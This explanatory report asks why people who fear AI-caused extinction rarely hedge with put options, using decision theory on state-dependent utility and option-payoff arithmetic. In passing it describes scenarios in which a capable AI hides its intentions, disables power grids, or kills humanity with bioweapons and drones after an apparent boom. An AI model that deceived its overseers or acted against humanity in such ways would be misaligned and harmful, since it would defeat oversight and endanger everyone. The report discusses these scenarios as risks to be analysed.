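# Why some people who expect an AI catastrophe do not hedge against it, and what that shows about their beliefs

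## The challenge: if you expect AI to kill everyone, why not bet on it?

Some people who study or write about artificial intelligence think that it may well kill everyone. In the usual scenario, AI systems come to outperform humans at nearly everything, pursue aims that nobody meant them to have, and get rid of humanity because it is in the way. Estimates of the probability vary. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), who is sceptical of such forecasts, cites two essays in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* in which the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander put the chance at one in five and at one in three. Critics point out that people who give such numbers seldom seem to spend their own money on betting on a crash or building shelters, and infer that the belief is not quite real. The usual reply is that neither would help, because if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to spend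 the winnings or come out of the shelter.

By August 2026, the British science writer Tom Chivers had lost patience with the question. His median expectation was that AI would boost the economy enormously, which would make betting against the market a terrible idea. He also saw a smaller but real risk that AI would kill everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless. The economist Tyler Cowen quoted this that month in *Mistakes in financial economics*, on his blog Marginal Revolution, and replied that nobody has to choose between investing and hedging. He advised keeping most of one's savings invested in the ordinary way and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which gain value when the market falls sharply. If the world turns out fine, he said, the money can be thought of as a mistaken insurance policy. He also thought that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps nearly all,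 include a visible crisis in which the options would pay out well before everyone died.

A month later the policy writer Matthew Yglesias took up the first half of Chivers's answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). Most of the investment advice he had heard from people worried about AI was bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic for the stock, or buying options that pay if the whole market shoots up. By his summary, they think AI will become transformatively capable and that this carries a real chance of human extinction. The extinction risk is why they want the policies they do, but the transformation matters more to an investor. Someone who wanted to trade against them would bet that AI is a bubble. Yglesias admitted that it was a little embarrassing for the worriers to look so much like optimists.

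### Where the challenge came from

Cowen had been asking the question for about two years. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, October 2024), he wrote about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members worry about AI. Cowen said they would master anything from animal welfare to asteroid risk, but he had never met one who understood finance equally well. When he asked whether they had thought about betting against the market, he said, they gave answers meant to get rid of the question.

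He listed ten answers. Some reflected ignorance or distaste: people didn't know how to do it, didn't see why they should have to gamble, or weren't buying stocks anyway. Several pointed to the money to be made from the opposite bet, since their friends had done well out of Nvidia, there was more to earn that way, and things would be great if the world didn't end. One person asked whether the stock market had predicted Hitler and the Second World War. Another said that nobody knows the date. The remaining two answers were that nobody can cash in if the world ends very suddenly, and that nobody needs money if it is ending soon. Chivers later gave a similar reply.

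Cowen answered only the complaint about gambling, saying that for someone with these views the trade is hedging. He left the other nine as an exercise for readers, who could ask an AI model for help, and allowed that more sophisticated defences might exist. In an addendum, he said his argument assumes that the end of the world has to be bad for prices at some point. That point comes before doom itself, when people recognise that it may be coming.

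In another post that month on Marginal Revolution (2024), Cowen described an informal debate at a conference in Berkeley, where several people insisted that the end would come as a complete surprise because a very capable AI would hide its intentions. Cowen thought this conceded too much, because if prices never fall in advance, then neither events nor arguments will ever persuade even a few more investors. He asked why anyone should already hold a view if twenty more years of evidence will not persuade more people of it.

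In early 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had made a related argument to the same audience. They argued that real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) should be high if people expected either explosive growth from aligned AI or extinction from unaligned AI. Rates were not high, so either transformative AI was decades away or the market was wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise.

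Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague at George Mason University, prefers a direct bet between two named people. He has one running with Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known forecaster of extinction, on whether humanity survives to 2030. Caplan disagrees with Cowen about what it means when someone doesn't trade on their own forecast. In *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*, Caplan imagines forecasting that unemployment will fall to 4 per cent and being told that he should therefore put everything he can borrow into shares. He says this does not follow, because investors may already expect the same thing, in which case today's prices already reflect the forecast. He does think it inconsistent to make a forecast and then refuse to bet with someone who disputes it. Cowen would presumably answer that investors do not expect an AI catastrophe, since he wrote in his 2024 post that prices offer basically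 no support for the predictions of doom.

People worried about AI sometimes offer to stake money themselves. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, poses the challenge in terms of savings rather than trades. At a festival, he heard a computer science professor tell the audience that AI was 99 per cent likely to make humanity extinct within about ten years. Bloom asked the professor afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor dodged the question.

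### Credences, hedges and options

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a meeting will waste their time. The 0.5 describes how confident the person feels, given what they know about the agenda and who is coming, and isn't calculated from a record of past meetings. This makes it hard for anyone else to check, which is one reason critics look at what people do with their money.

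Economists use expected utility to get from credences to choices. They multiply the credence in each possible outcome of a choice by how good or bad that outcome would be for the person, then add up the results. If a homeowner has a credence of 1 in 500 that a $400,000 house will burn down this year, the expected loss is $800. Paying $1,000 for full insurance still makes sense if losing the house would be more than 500 times as bad for the homeowner as losing $1,000.

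Fire insurance is a hedge, which is something people buy because it pays or protects them in a bad outcome. The policy is still worth buying even if the homeowner and the insurer agree exactly on the chance of fire. So Caplan's point about the market already agreeing counts mostly against trades meant to beat the market. It counts less against trades meant to soften a loss, the kind Cowen says he is recommending.

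A short position is a trade that gains when a price falls. A trader who borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys it back at $60 and returns it makes $40. If the share rises to $300 instead, the trader loses $200, and there is no limit on the possible loss. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. $2 might buy the right to sell a $100 share for $70 at any time in the next year. If the share falls to $40, that right is worth $30. If it never falls below $70, the buyer loses only the $2. A contributor to Econlib (2015) explained the strategy of the trader and writer Nassim Taleb along these lines. The buyer of puts loses a little on most trades, gains a lot in the rare crash, and does not claim to know when the crash will come.

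Chivers had talked about "shorting things", and Cowen suggested buying puts instead. In the boom that Chivers expects, a short seller could be ruined, while someone who bought puts would lose only the $5,000 or $10,000 a year spent on them.

### The two arguments, step by step

The critics' argument goes like this:

1. The person says that an AI catastrophe has a substantial probability.
2. Anyone who gave it that credence would gain by hedging.
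3. The person could hedge, at a price they can afford.
4. The person does not hedge.
5. So the person does not believe what they say.

The evidence that worriers do not hedge is mostly Cowen's impression from asking many people, not a survey. In 2024 he could name one pessimist, the writer Aella, whom he took to be in effect short the market. In 2026 he wrote that few worriers, if any, were buying puts. Critics also assume, usually without saying so, that people generally take a gain they can see and afford. Without that assumption, someone could sincerely expect a catastrophe and still never get round to betting on it.

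The reply goes like this:

1. A hedge has value only if somebody remains to use what it pays or protects.
2. In the catastrophe that the person expects, nobody remains.
3. So a hedge would cost this person something and give them nothing.
4. So a sincere believer would not hedge.

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "catastrophe". The reply is about a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to use money or shelter. Human extinction is the clearest case. Cowen has in mind a catastrophe with a warning period, when the crisis is visible but people are alive and money still buys things.

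Some published scenarios have no warning period. Alexander helped write one, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the ending that Pinker quotes, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, and the Dow Jones index passes one million, about twenty times its level in late 2026. Then, in mid-2030, the AI releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and on submarines. In that story, an investor who bought puts every year would have lost the premium every year, and a bunker would have only briefly delayed its owner's death.

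The next section covers the claim that a hedge needs a surviving user, because that claim determines whether a bet can show anything about an outcome in which money is worthless. Whether a believer could hedge, and would gain by it, depends on the hedge, so short positions and puts, bunkers, and saving and borrowing each have a section. Each section also tests the reply that nobody would remain to benefit. The report then covers evidence on how people behave when they expect death or the end of the world, which bears on the unstated assumption that people act on what they expect. It then turns to the critics' final inference, from a missing hedge to a missing belief, and to some ways of checking what a person believes without a payout after extinction.

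### Lying, overstating, and not acting on a belief

Critics who fault someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent but doesn't hedge against it could be making any of three accusations, and they often conflate them.

The harshest charge is that the person is lying. They say 25 per cent but privately think the chance is close to zero, and they have something to gain from the larger number. Prediction Market Prof (2026) made a similar charge in September 2026, after several AI company insiders had given high probabilities of extinction. *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All* called the estimates "bullshit" in the sense of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for claims that people make without caring whether they are true. This differs from lying, because a liar keeps track of the truth. The newsletter guessed that the motive was that the companies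 were preparing to cut their capital spending. Accusations of this sort depend on a claim about motive, and the fact that the accused hasn't bought put options adds little support.

A person can also overstate their credence without lying, because they have misjudged it themselves. They sincerely say 25 per cent, but every choice they make fits a credence of perhaps 2 per cent, and the critic takes the choices as better evidence of what they believe. Cowen makes this charge at the end of his answer to Chivers, where he suggests that perhaps the worriers do not buy the puts because deep down their own intuitions tell them that "it really won't be that bad after all".

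The third accusation is that the belief does not guide action. The person really does hold a credence of 25 per cent, and would give that number under any honest questioning, but ignores it when choosing a pension. Most people who have put off writing a will treat their own deaths this way. Bloom's guess that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived is closest to this accusation. Cowen moved towards it too in a follow-up the same August, Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), where he speculated that worriers cling to the more dramatic fear because it holds their social group together.

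The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to worry about AI. A listener should discount the worriers' numbers if they overstate, but if they merely fail to act on what they believe, 25 per cent may still be their honest reading of the evidence, and the missing hedge reflects how they manage their money.

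## Why a bet cannot reveal belief in an outcome where money is worthless

When Cowen and Caplan ask worriers to put money behind their forecasts, they rely on a method for inferring a person's credences from the bets they would accept. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti each developed it between the world wars. If someone would pay at most 30 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow, their credence in rain is 0.3. De Finetti (1937) held in *La prévision* that the terms on which a person would bet on an event reveal how probable they think it is. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, quotes this passage as the founding claim of the approach.

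A person is coherent if nobody can sell them a set of tickets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who buys a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another that pays $1 if it doesn't, at 60 cents each, has spent $1.20 to collect $1. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that people are coherent exactly when their ticket prices obey the rules of probability. *On rereading Savage* (2021), a guide to the theory, points out that the proof assumes money measures what people want.

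Asking people what they think would be simpler, but economists prefer bets because, as the philosopher Jean Baccelli explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), they want the beliefs on which a person is ready to act. Cowen and Caplan want bets for much the same reason. A bet is a modest form of action, since the bettor tries only to profit from what they think will happen, not to change it.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage turned the idea into a general theory. He started from a person's preferences among acts and set rules for those preferences. An act is a list of what the person would get in each possible outcome. Someone who follows the rules chooses as if they assigned a probability to every outcome and a utility to every prize, and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. Under one of the rules, a person who would rather bet $10 on rain than on a dry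 day must also prefer rain when the bet is $1,000. An observer can then conclude that this person thinks rain is more likely.

That conclusion depends on the prize being equally good to have in both outcomes. Most people would rather win an umbrella on a wet day than on a dry one, even if they expect the day to be dry. Money usually avoids this problem because a dollar buys about as much on a wet day as on a dry one. When the worth of a dollar to a person depends on which outcome occurs, economists speak of state-dependent utility ("state" is their word for an outcome). Human extinction could change the worth of a dollar more than almost any other outcome.

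### A ticket that pays out on extinction

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 that humanity will be extinct by a certain date, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays $100 if it is. Leave aside who would honour the ticket. If she buys it for x dollars and humanity survives, she is x dollars poorer. If humanity dies out, she is 100 − x dollars richer. Let k be the worth of a dollar to her in the extinction outcome, relative to the worth of a dollar if humanity survives. The most she will pay is the price at which her expected loss equals her expected gain:

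0.8x = 0.2k(100 − x)

If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not extinction happens, k is 1 and she will pay up to $20. De Finetti would correctly read this as a credence of 0.2. If a dollar after extinction is worth a tenth as much, k is 0.1 and she will pay at most $2.44. If it is worth nothing, k is 0 and she will pay nothing.

At $2.44, she bets exactly like someone who has a credence of 0.024 in extinction and values a dollar equally in both outcomes. Her credence of 0.2 amounts to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by k gives the odds at which she bets, so at k = 0.1 she bets at 1 to 40, which corresponds to a credence of 1/41, or 0.024. The price she will pay depends on both her credence and k, and a bookmaker who sees only that price cannot tell how much each contributes.

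At k = 0 her bets on survival are misleading too. She will pay any price below $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives, because she would lose the bet only in the outcome where she has no use for the money. So someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that everyone dies will bet like someone who is certain that everyone lives. For the same reason, the bullish portfolios that Yglesias found a little embarrassing are consistent with their owners' fears.

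If k is exactly zero, a higher credence does not raise the price someone would pay for the ticket. The professor who told Bloom's festival audience that extinction was 99 per cent likely would pay no more than someone who thought the idea ridiculous.

### Many credences fit the same choices

It might seem that a cleverer set of bets, with more tickets and different stakes, would reveal the woman's credence. The economist Elias Tsakas explains in *Belief identification by proxy* (2025) why it would not. Suppose an observer has a complete record of how a person would choose between every pair of acts, and that some set of credences p and utilities u accounts for all of it. Now take any other set of credences q that gives every outcome at least some probability, which mathematicians call having full support. In each outcome s, multiply the utility by p(s)/q(s). Then

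Σ p(s) × u(s) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s)

where u(s) is the utility of whatever the act gives the person in outcome s. The two sides are equal for every act, so the person would make exactly the same choices under q and the rescaled utilities as under p and the original ones. Choices between acts therefore fit any full-support credences at all, unless the observer already knows how the worth of money varies from one outcome to another.

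The woman's price of $2.44 fits a credence of 0.024 if k is 1, 0.2 if k is 0.1, 0.5 if k is 0.025, and 0.9 if k is a little under 0.003. Offering her more tickets would not help an observer choose among these combinations, because all four would fit the new prices equally well.

Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may or may not recover within the year. She can buy an insurance policy for $10,000 that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she is indifferent between buying it and not. With the policy, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers will infer that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But she loves her husband, and money would mean more to her if they could enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth 81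 times as much to her when he is well, her indifference means that she gives him only a 10 per cent chance.

Whether this matters depends on what the observer wants to know. An insurer who only wants to predict which policies the wife will buy can safely assume that she is 90 per cent confident, because every combination that fits her past choices predicts the same later choices of that kind. A friend who makes the same assumption to judge whether her husband is likely to recover could be badly wrong. Similarly, a broker who sells put options to people worried about AI only needs to predict what they will buy, but a voter or a minister who wants to learn from them how dangerous AI is needs to know what they believe.

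Ramsey built his method on events he called "ethically neutral", such as a coin toss, whose outcome doesn't matter to the person in itself. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away, since nobody can tell from a person's choices that money is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens. Even if that objection fails, the method doesn't cover extinction, because people who fear extinction care whether it happens.

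### The devastated husband

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty with Savage in correspondence that the economist Jacques Drèze later printed. Aumann's side appears as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Aumann's example, a man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. If the man bets on the result, what do his bets show about her chances?

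In Baccelli's fuller version of the story, the husband, Mr Smith, is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife wants his honest opinion before she agrees to the operation. She asks a decision theorist to find it out by offering him bets. Baccelli gives Mr Smith definite credences and considers four ways his wife's death might change what money means to him.

In the version closest to extinction, Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that $100 would be worth no more to him than $0. He thinks the operation is as likely to fail as to succeed, but he will pay nothing for a ticket that pays $100 if it fails, and any price short of $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if it succeeds. His choices follow all of Savage's rules, so the decision theorist, who applies the method correctly, has to tell Mrs Smith that her husband is certain she will live. That is wrong, but she might well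 go ahead with the operation because of it.

For this husband, the failure of the operation is what Savage called a null event, meaning that changing what he would get if it failed would never change which act he prefers. Baccelli points out that an event can be null for two different reasons. It is cognitively null if the person thinks it impossible, and conatively null if nothing they could get in it matters to them. A man who is sure that his wife will survive and a man whose life would lose all meaning without her will make identical bets. Savage's method therefore assigns failure a probability of zero for both men, which is correct only for the confident one. The other man's choices are compatible with any probability of failure short of certainty.

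The error is smaller if a failed operation would only leave Mr Smith downhearted, with every dollar giving him half as much pleasure as before. Then k is 0.5, and he bets as though the operation had a two in three chance of success, although he still thinks the chances are even. He again follows all of Savage's rules, and nothing in his choices suggests that anything is wrong.

Mr Smith's bets can reveal the other two reactions. If widowhood would make him more cautious about money, the event he seems to think more likely can depend on the size of the prize. In Baccelli's numbers, when the prize is $100, he would rather bet on an event with a one in ten chance, in which his wife lives, than on her death, which he thinks has a one in two chance. When the prize is $9, he prefers to bet on her death. If he would instead become an ascetic and regard money as a burden, he would rather hold a ticket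 that can never pay than one that pays if she dies. Read as a sign of belief, that choice implies that he thinks an impossible event is more likely than a possible one. An observer who sees either pattern at least knows not to infer his beliefs from his bets.

Savage answered Aumann by describing the prizes more fully. On his account, Mr Smith is choosing between prizes such as "$50 and my wife is dead" and "$50 and my wife is alive", which can each have a fixed utility. Baccelli replies that Savage's theory then requires Mr Smith to have preferences among acts that make no sense, such as one that gives him "$50 and my wife is alive" in the outcome where she has died. In the case of extinction, the theory would require a person to consider receiving "$100 and humanity survives" after humanity has died out. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious but said, in a remark Tsakas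 quotes, that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Another of Baccelli's examples is even closer to the AI debate. You need to know who will win an election in a distant country, so you consult a local expert. She believes that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster for her country that she would not care about any money she had won by predicting it. If you go by her bets, you will conclude that he has no chance. In the AI debate, too, outsiders want an expert's judgement about a disaster and look at what she does with her money instead of asking her. The case for setting k to zero is stronger for extinction, because the election expert could still change her mind a week later and find that she would have liked the winnings after all, which nobody could do after extinction.

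#### Asking hypothetical questions

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed a partial solution, which is to ask people about imaginary lotteries in which the chance of each outcome is already fixed. An economist might ask Mr Smith to suppose that there is a 50 per cent chance his wife dies, and then ask whether he would want $100 rather than nothing if she did. If he would, money still matters to him in that event, and his refusal to bet on her death must come from thinking it impossible. If he doesn't care, the event is conatively null. By comparing such answers with their real bets, the economist can also work out the true credences of the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands.

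The method cannot identify the devastated husband's exact credence. As Baccelli puts it, the method identifies beliefs only "up to a conatively null event". The limitation is worse for extinction than for the operation. If asked whether they would like an extra $100 in a world with no people in it, someone who thinks AI extinction absurd and someone who thinks it quite likely will presumably both say that it makes no difference. Extinction is conatively null for both, so neither their bets nor their answers to such questions will tell them apart. Baccelli's later paper considers other ways to recover beliefs from choices, but it assumes that there are no null events, and Baccelli admits that its solutions make little progress with them. Tsakas's own remedy, which has people bet on a related event in which they have no separate stake, belongs with the other proposed tests of belief.

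None of this helps the worriers prove that they are sincere. The devastated husband's bets show only that he might think the operation will fail. Similarly, refusing to pay anything for a ticket on extinction is equally consistent with a credence of 0.2 and a credence of zero. A purchase is more informative. If someone with no other reason to want the ticket pays even a few cents for it, they must think that extinction is possible and that money would be worth something to them if extinction happened.

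### What relative prices leave out

Cowen also looked at markets, and wrote that prices offer basically no support for the predictions of doom. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, shows why one kind of price could not offer any.

In finance theory, an asset's price today depends on what it will pay in each future outcome and on how much investors value a dollar in that outcome. Economists call this value the stochastic discount factor, or M. To price an asset, they multiply its payment in each outcome by M and take the probability-weighted average. They normally assume that M is above zero in every outcome, because otherwise investors could get a chance of a payout for nothing. But if an asset pays only in an outcome with no people, nobody has a reason to take it, even for free. Andrews and Farboodi therefore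 allow M to be zero after extinction. They add that M could also be zero in a world so abundant that everyone can have whatever they want.

Take two assets that make payments Y and Z on the same future date and at no other time. Write E for the average over outcomes, P(M > 0) for the probability that money still has some value on that date, and a vertical bar for "given that". Then

price of Y = E[MY] = P(M > 0) × E[MY | M > 0]

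price of Y ÷ price of Z = E[MY | M > 0] ÷ E[MZ | M > 0]

The probability that money still has value multiplies both prices, so it cancels out of their ratio. The ratio therefore depends only on what investors expect if they are around to spend the money.

For example, suppose investors think there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction before 2040. If humanity survives, they expect a stake in a company to pay $150 in 2040 and a bond to pay $100. For simplicity, let M be 1 whenever people survive. The stake then costs $120 today and the bond $80. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of extinction to 60 per cent and change no other belief, the prices fall to $60 and $40. The stake is still worth one and a half bonds, so a trader who foresaw this change, sold the stake short for $120 and bought one and a half bonds with the proceeds would have made nothing.

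The same is true of the price of a put option relative to a bond that matures when the option expires. Cheap puts can show that investors don't expect a crash in the futures where they are alive to collect, but not that they expect to be alive. Both prices in the example did halve against money in hand today, so comparing payments at different dates may reveal such a belief. Andrews and Farboodi look for signs of AI beliefs in bond yields.

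### How close to zero k has to be

Most of the argument so far covers the case where a dollar is worth exactly nothing after extinction. If it is worth a little, the bet reveals something about belief, and how much it reveals depends on the person's credence. The table shows the most that people with various credences would pay for the $100 ticket.

| Credence in extinction | k = 1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.01 | k = 0 |
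| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.02 | $0 |
| 0.2 | $20.00 | $2.44 | $0.25 | $0 |
| 0.5 | $50.00 | $9.09 | $0.99 | $0 |
| 0.99 | $99.00 | $90.83 | $49.75 | $0 |

If money is worth only 1% as much after a catastrophe as it would be otherwise (k = 0.01), someone who thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance will bet almost as if they thought it impossible, but someone who puts the chance at 99% would still pay about half the ticket's face value. Reluctance to bet is therefore harder to explain in people who are almost sure of doom, unless money would be worth nothing at all.

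The bettor's death alone doesn't make a payout worthless. People buy life insurance, which pays only after they have died, because they care about the family they would leave behind. An AI catastrophe that killed the policyholder but spared their children would leave k well above zero, whereas extinction would kill the heirs too. Similarly, for people who plan to give their money away, as many effective altruists do, their own deaths would hardly reduce the good that their money could do. For them, k depends on whether anyone is left whom money can still help.

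A warning period weakens the argument more. Suppose the woman with a credence of 0.2 thinks that in half of the scenarios that end in extinction, the ticket would pay out months earlier, while a dollar was still worth as much to her as ever. Averaged over those scenarios, k is then 0.5, and she should pay up to $11.11. If she agrees with Cowen that nearly all the bad scenarios include a visible crisis, and puts the share at nine in ten, she should pay up to $18.37, which is close to what de Finetti would have expected. Chivers, who thought the bet would be pointless, is in effect assuming that k is close to zero. Cowen and Chivers could have the same credence in extinction and still disagree about the puts.

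In a crisis, k could even be above 1. Someone who thought money might still buy a last attempt to stop the disaster, or a way to get their family to safety, might value a dollar then at three times its ordinary worth. With a credence of 0.2, they would pay up to $42.86 for the ticket and would look more than twice as worried as they are. So a believer who expects a long and expensive crisis has a strong reason to hedge, and their failure to do so would be harder to explain.

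The result about relative prices also depends on M being zero. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish extinction from the disasters economists usually study, in which people become much poorer but assets still pay. Investors value a safe dollar more in such a disaster, so fear of one can raise the price of safe bonds. If investors expected a warning period of this kind before extinction, and the assets paid out during it, the bond in the earlier example could rise in price relative to the stake, and a trader who had anticipated this could profit.

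### What people already own

Bets can mislead about belief even when nobody expects extinction and the winner will be able to spend the money. Cowen's fellow blogger Alex Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". The LessWrong post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* quotes the economist Noah Smith's objection that the risk of a bet depends mainly on how it relates to everything else the person owns. One commenter on the post gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes after spending years studying them. He would be too proud of his work to mind losing if they existed, and winning would be a small comfort if they didn't.

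Wealth can have the same effect on an ordinary hedge. Suppose a woman has $100,000, nearly all of it in technology shares, and would have $25,000 after a crash. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists call this worth the marginal utility of money, and often assume that it doubles whenever wealth halves. A dollar would then be worth four times as much to her after a crash, so k is 4. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a crash, she will pay up to about $17 for a ticket that pays $100 if one happens. An observer who ignored her portfolio would think that she put the chance of a crash at about 17 per cent.

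An observer can also make the opposite error. Anyone who told Cowen that they weren't buying stocks anyway had a point, since someone who owns no shares loses less in a crash and has less reason to pay for protection. Tsakas considers a similar case in which the paralysed man's wife has already bought a policy that the observer doesn't know about. She may turn down a second one because she is already covered, however pessimistic she is about her husband.

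A person's job can also affect whether they hedge. Another commenter on the LessWrong post had landed an unexpectedly good job, worried that the company might go bankrupt and considered buying puts on its shares. The commenter decided against it because staff had to disclose their holdings and the employer would have disapproved. Someone who works at an AI company and is paid partly in its stock would lose more than most people if the AI boom collapsed. They may have good reason to bet against the industry even if they think a collapse is unlikely, but may still not do so because their employer forbids it.

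## Short positions and put options: when they would pay

If money is worthless after extinction, a financial hedge has to pay out beforehand to be useful. Cowen thinks it usually would. Most people who disagree with him accept that puts pay out in a market crash, but doubt that a crash would come before extinction.

### Cowen's proposal

Cowen's $5,000 or $10,000 a year would buy puts on the whole market, with a strike price (the price at which the owner can sell) far below the market's current level. He does not want anyone to borrow for this or to go net short, which means holding more bets on a fall than on a rise. On Marginal Revolution he recalls the trader Victor Niederhoffer's view that an investor should never go net short, and says his own view is "not so different".

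If a share index stands at 100 and a one-year put with a strike price of 70 costs 1, $10,000 buys puts on $1 million worth of shares. If the index falls to 40, the puts are worth $300,000. If it stays well above 70, they expire worthless. A saver with $200,000 in shares could buy puts on all of them for $2,000 a year, so Cowen's sums would suit someone fairly rich, or someone who wants to come out of the crash ahead.

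The owner can sell the puts at any point, without waiting for the index to drop below 70. They become more valuable as soon as the market falls and traders start to expect bigger swings. This matters if the time between the first alarm and the catastrophe is short.

A short seller's losses would keep growing during the boom that many worriers expect, and their broker would demand more cash. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, warns that a person who is right about an AI collapse could lose everything before market prices reflect it. The buyer of a put, by contrast, can lose only the price of the option.

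Some people worried about AI told Cowen that markets price remote risks badly. He replied that this is all the more reason to buy puts. If sellers ignore AI when they set the price, a put that protects against ordinary crashes also protects against AI crashes at no extra cost.

### What a put would do in different AI futures

Share prices and human welfare usually fall together in a disaster, but with AI they might not.

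In a boom that everyone survives, the puts expire worthless every year. A buyer who spends $10,000 a year on them loses $100,000 over ten years, plus whatever that money would have earned in a soaring market. But the rest of the buyer's savings have soared too, and money matters less to someone that rich.

If the boom ends in sudden extinction, as in *AI 2027*, the puts also expire worthless every year until the last, when nobody is alive to collect on them. Share prices might be at a record on the final day, so an investor could not use them to tell this future from one in which AI goes well.

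Cowen is thinking of a crash during a warning period. An AI system might disable power grids, or a government might lose control of one and order data centres to shut. Investors would sell, the puts would rise sharply in value, and their owner would have weeks or months to use the money. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post mostly sceptical of such trades, concedes that a gradual catastrophe would probably hurt the AI companies first and that people who had shorted them could benefit for a few months.

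Puts are even more useful in a disaster that leaves survivors and working markets. Early in 2026 the firm Citrini Research published an essay imagining such a disaster, in which AI kills nobody. As summarized in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026), companies rush to replace their staff with AI, and then demand for their products disappears. Shares fall 38 per cent and displaced workers cannot pay their loans. Axios doubted that companies could cut jobs so fast, or that Washington would do so little about it. With the index at 62, the put in the example would pay 8, or eight times its cost. In *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought experiment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expressed dread that finance people regard this as the tail risk, since he thinks that in a world with AI that capable "we probably all die". If he is right, the put covers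 only the milder of two dangers. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also leave survivors, but there might be no exchange left to pay them.

Puts are the wrong hedge if share prices keep rising while people lose control. Suppose AI systems came to run most companies, and the companies traded mainly with one another. Profits could climb while human workers lost their incomes and any say over what happened next. Someone who kept buying puts would lose money every year and would be better off owning more shares.

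Puts would also pay if AI disappointed and AI shares collapsed. Someone who fears extinction would welcome that outcome. A person who thinks AI is a bubble therefore has a simpler reason to buy puts than most worriers do, and a broker who saw only the order could not tell which of them placed it.

### How much a put has to return

The following numbers are illustrative. Anna and Ben both have a credence of 0.2 that AI will cause extinction within ten years. Anna thinks that half of those scenarios include a usable crash first, meaning one in which she could collect her winnings and spend them. Ben thinks that only 2 per cent of them do. The chance of a usable crash over the ten years is therefore 10 per cent for Anna and 0.4 per cent for Ben. If the chance q is the same every year until the crash comes, then

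1 − (1 − q)^10 = 0.10 for Anna, and 0.004 for Ben

which makes q about 1.05 per cent for Anna and 0.04 per cent for Ben. If a dollar is worth the same to them in every outcome, a put breaks even when q times its payout equals its cost. Anna needs a payout of about 95 times what she spends in a year, and Ben needs about 2,500 times.

The crash of March 2020 gives some idea of how much puts can realistically return. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell 34 per cent between 19 February and 23 March. By a rough calculation with the standard option-pricing formula, a one-year put with a strike price 30 per cent below the February peak would have cost about 1 per cent of the index before the crash and been worth about 13 times as much at the bottom. This assumes that traders expected annual volatility of 27 per cent beforehand and 40 per cent at the bottom. Puts with only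 weeks to run did better. Universa Investments, a fund that Taleb advises and that specialises in this trade, told its clients that it had returned 3,612 per cent that March, or about 37 times their money. That return is on the capital in the fund, which is not quite the same as a year's spending on puts, but it is still well short of what Anna needs.

An AI crisis might cause a far deeper fall, but a put's payout is limited because the index cannot go below zero. The put with a strike price of 70 and a cost of 1 would return 50 times its cost if the index fell to 20, and at most 70 times at expiry. A put with a strike price of 50 might cost 0.2. It would return 150 times its cost if the index fell to 20, and 250 times if every share became worthless. That would be enough for Anna, but Ben would need ten times as much.

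This calculation understates the value of puts in two ways. First, it leaves out ordinary crashes. Option sellers charge enough that buyers lose money on average, but buyers still get some of it back. If ordinary crashes return 60 cents of every dollar spent on puts in the long run, AI crashes only have to return the other 40 cents for the buyer to break even. Second, the calculation assumes that a dollar is worth no more in a crash than at other times. To someone whose wealth has fallen by three-quarters, it could be worth four times as much.

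| What the calculation counts | Return Anna needs | Return Ben needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only AI crashes | 95 times | 2,500 times |
| Ordinary crashes also return 60 cents per dollar | 38 times | 1,000 times |
| Only AI crashes, but a dollar is worth four times as much in one | 24 times | 620 times |

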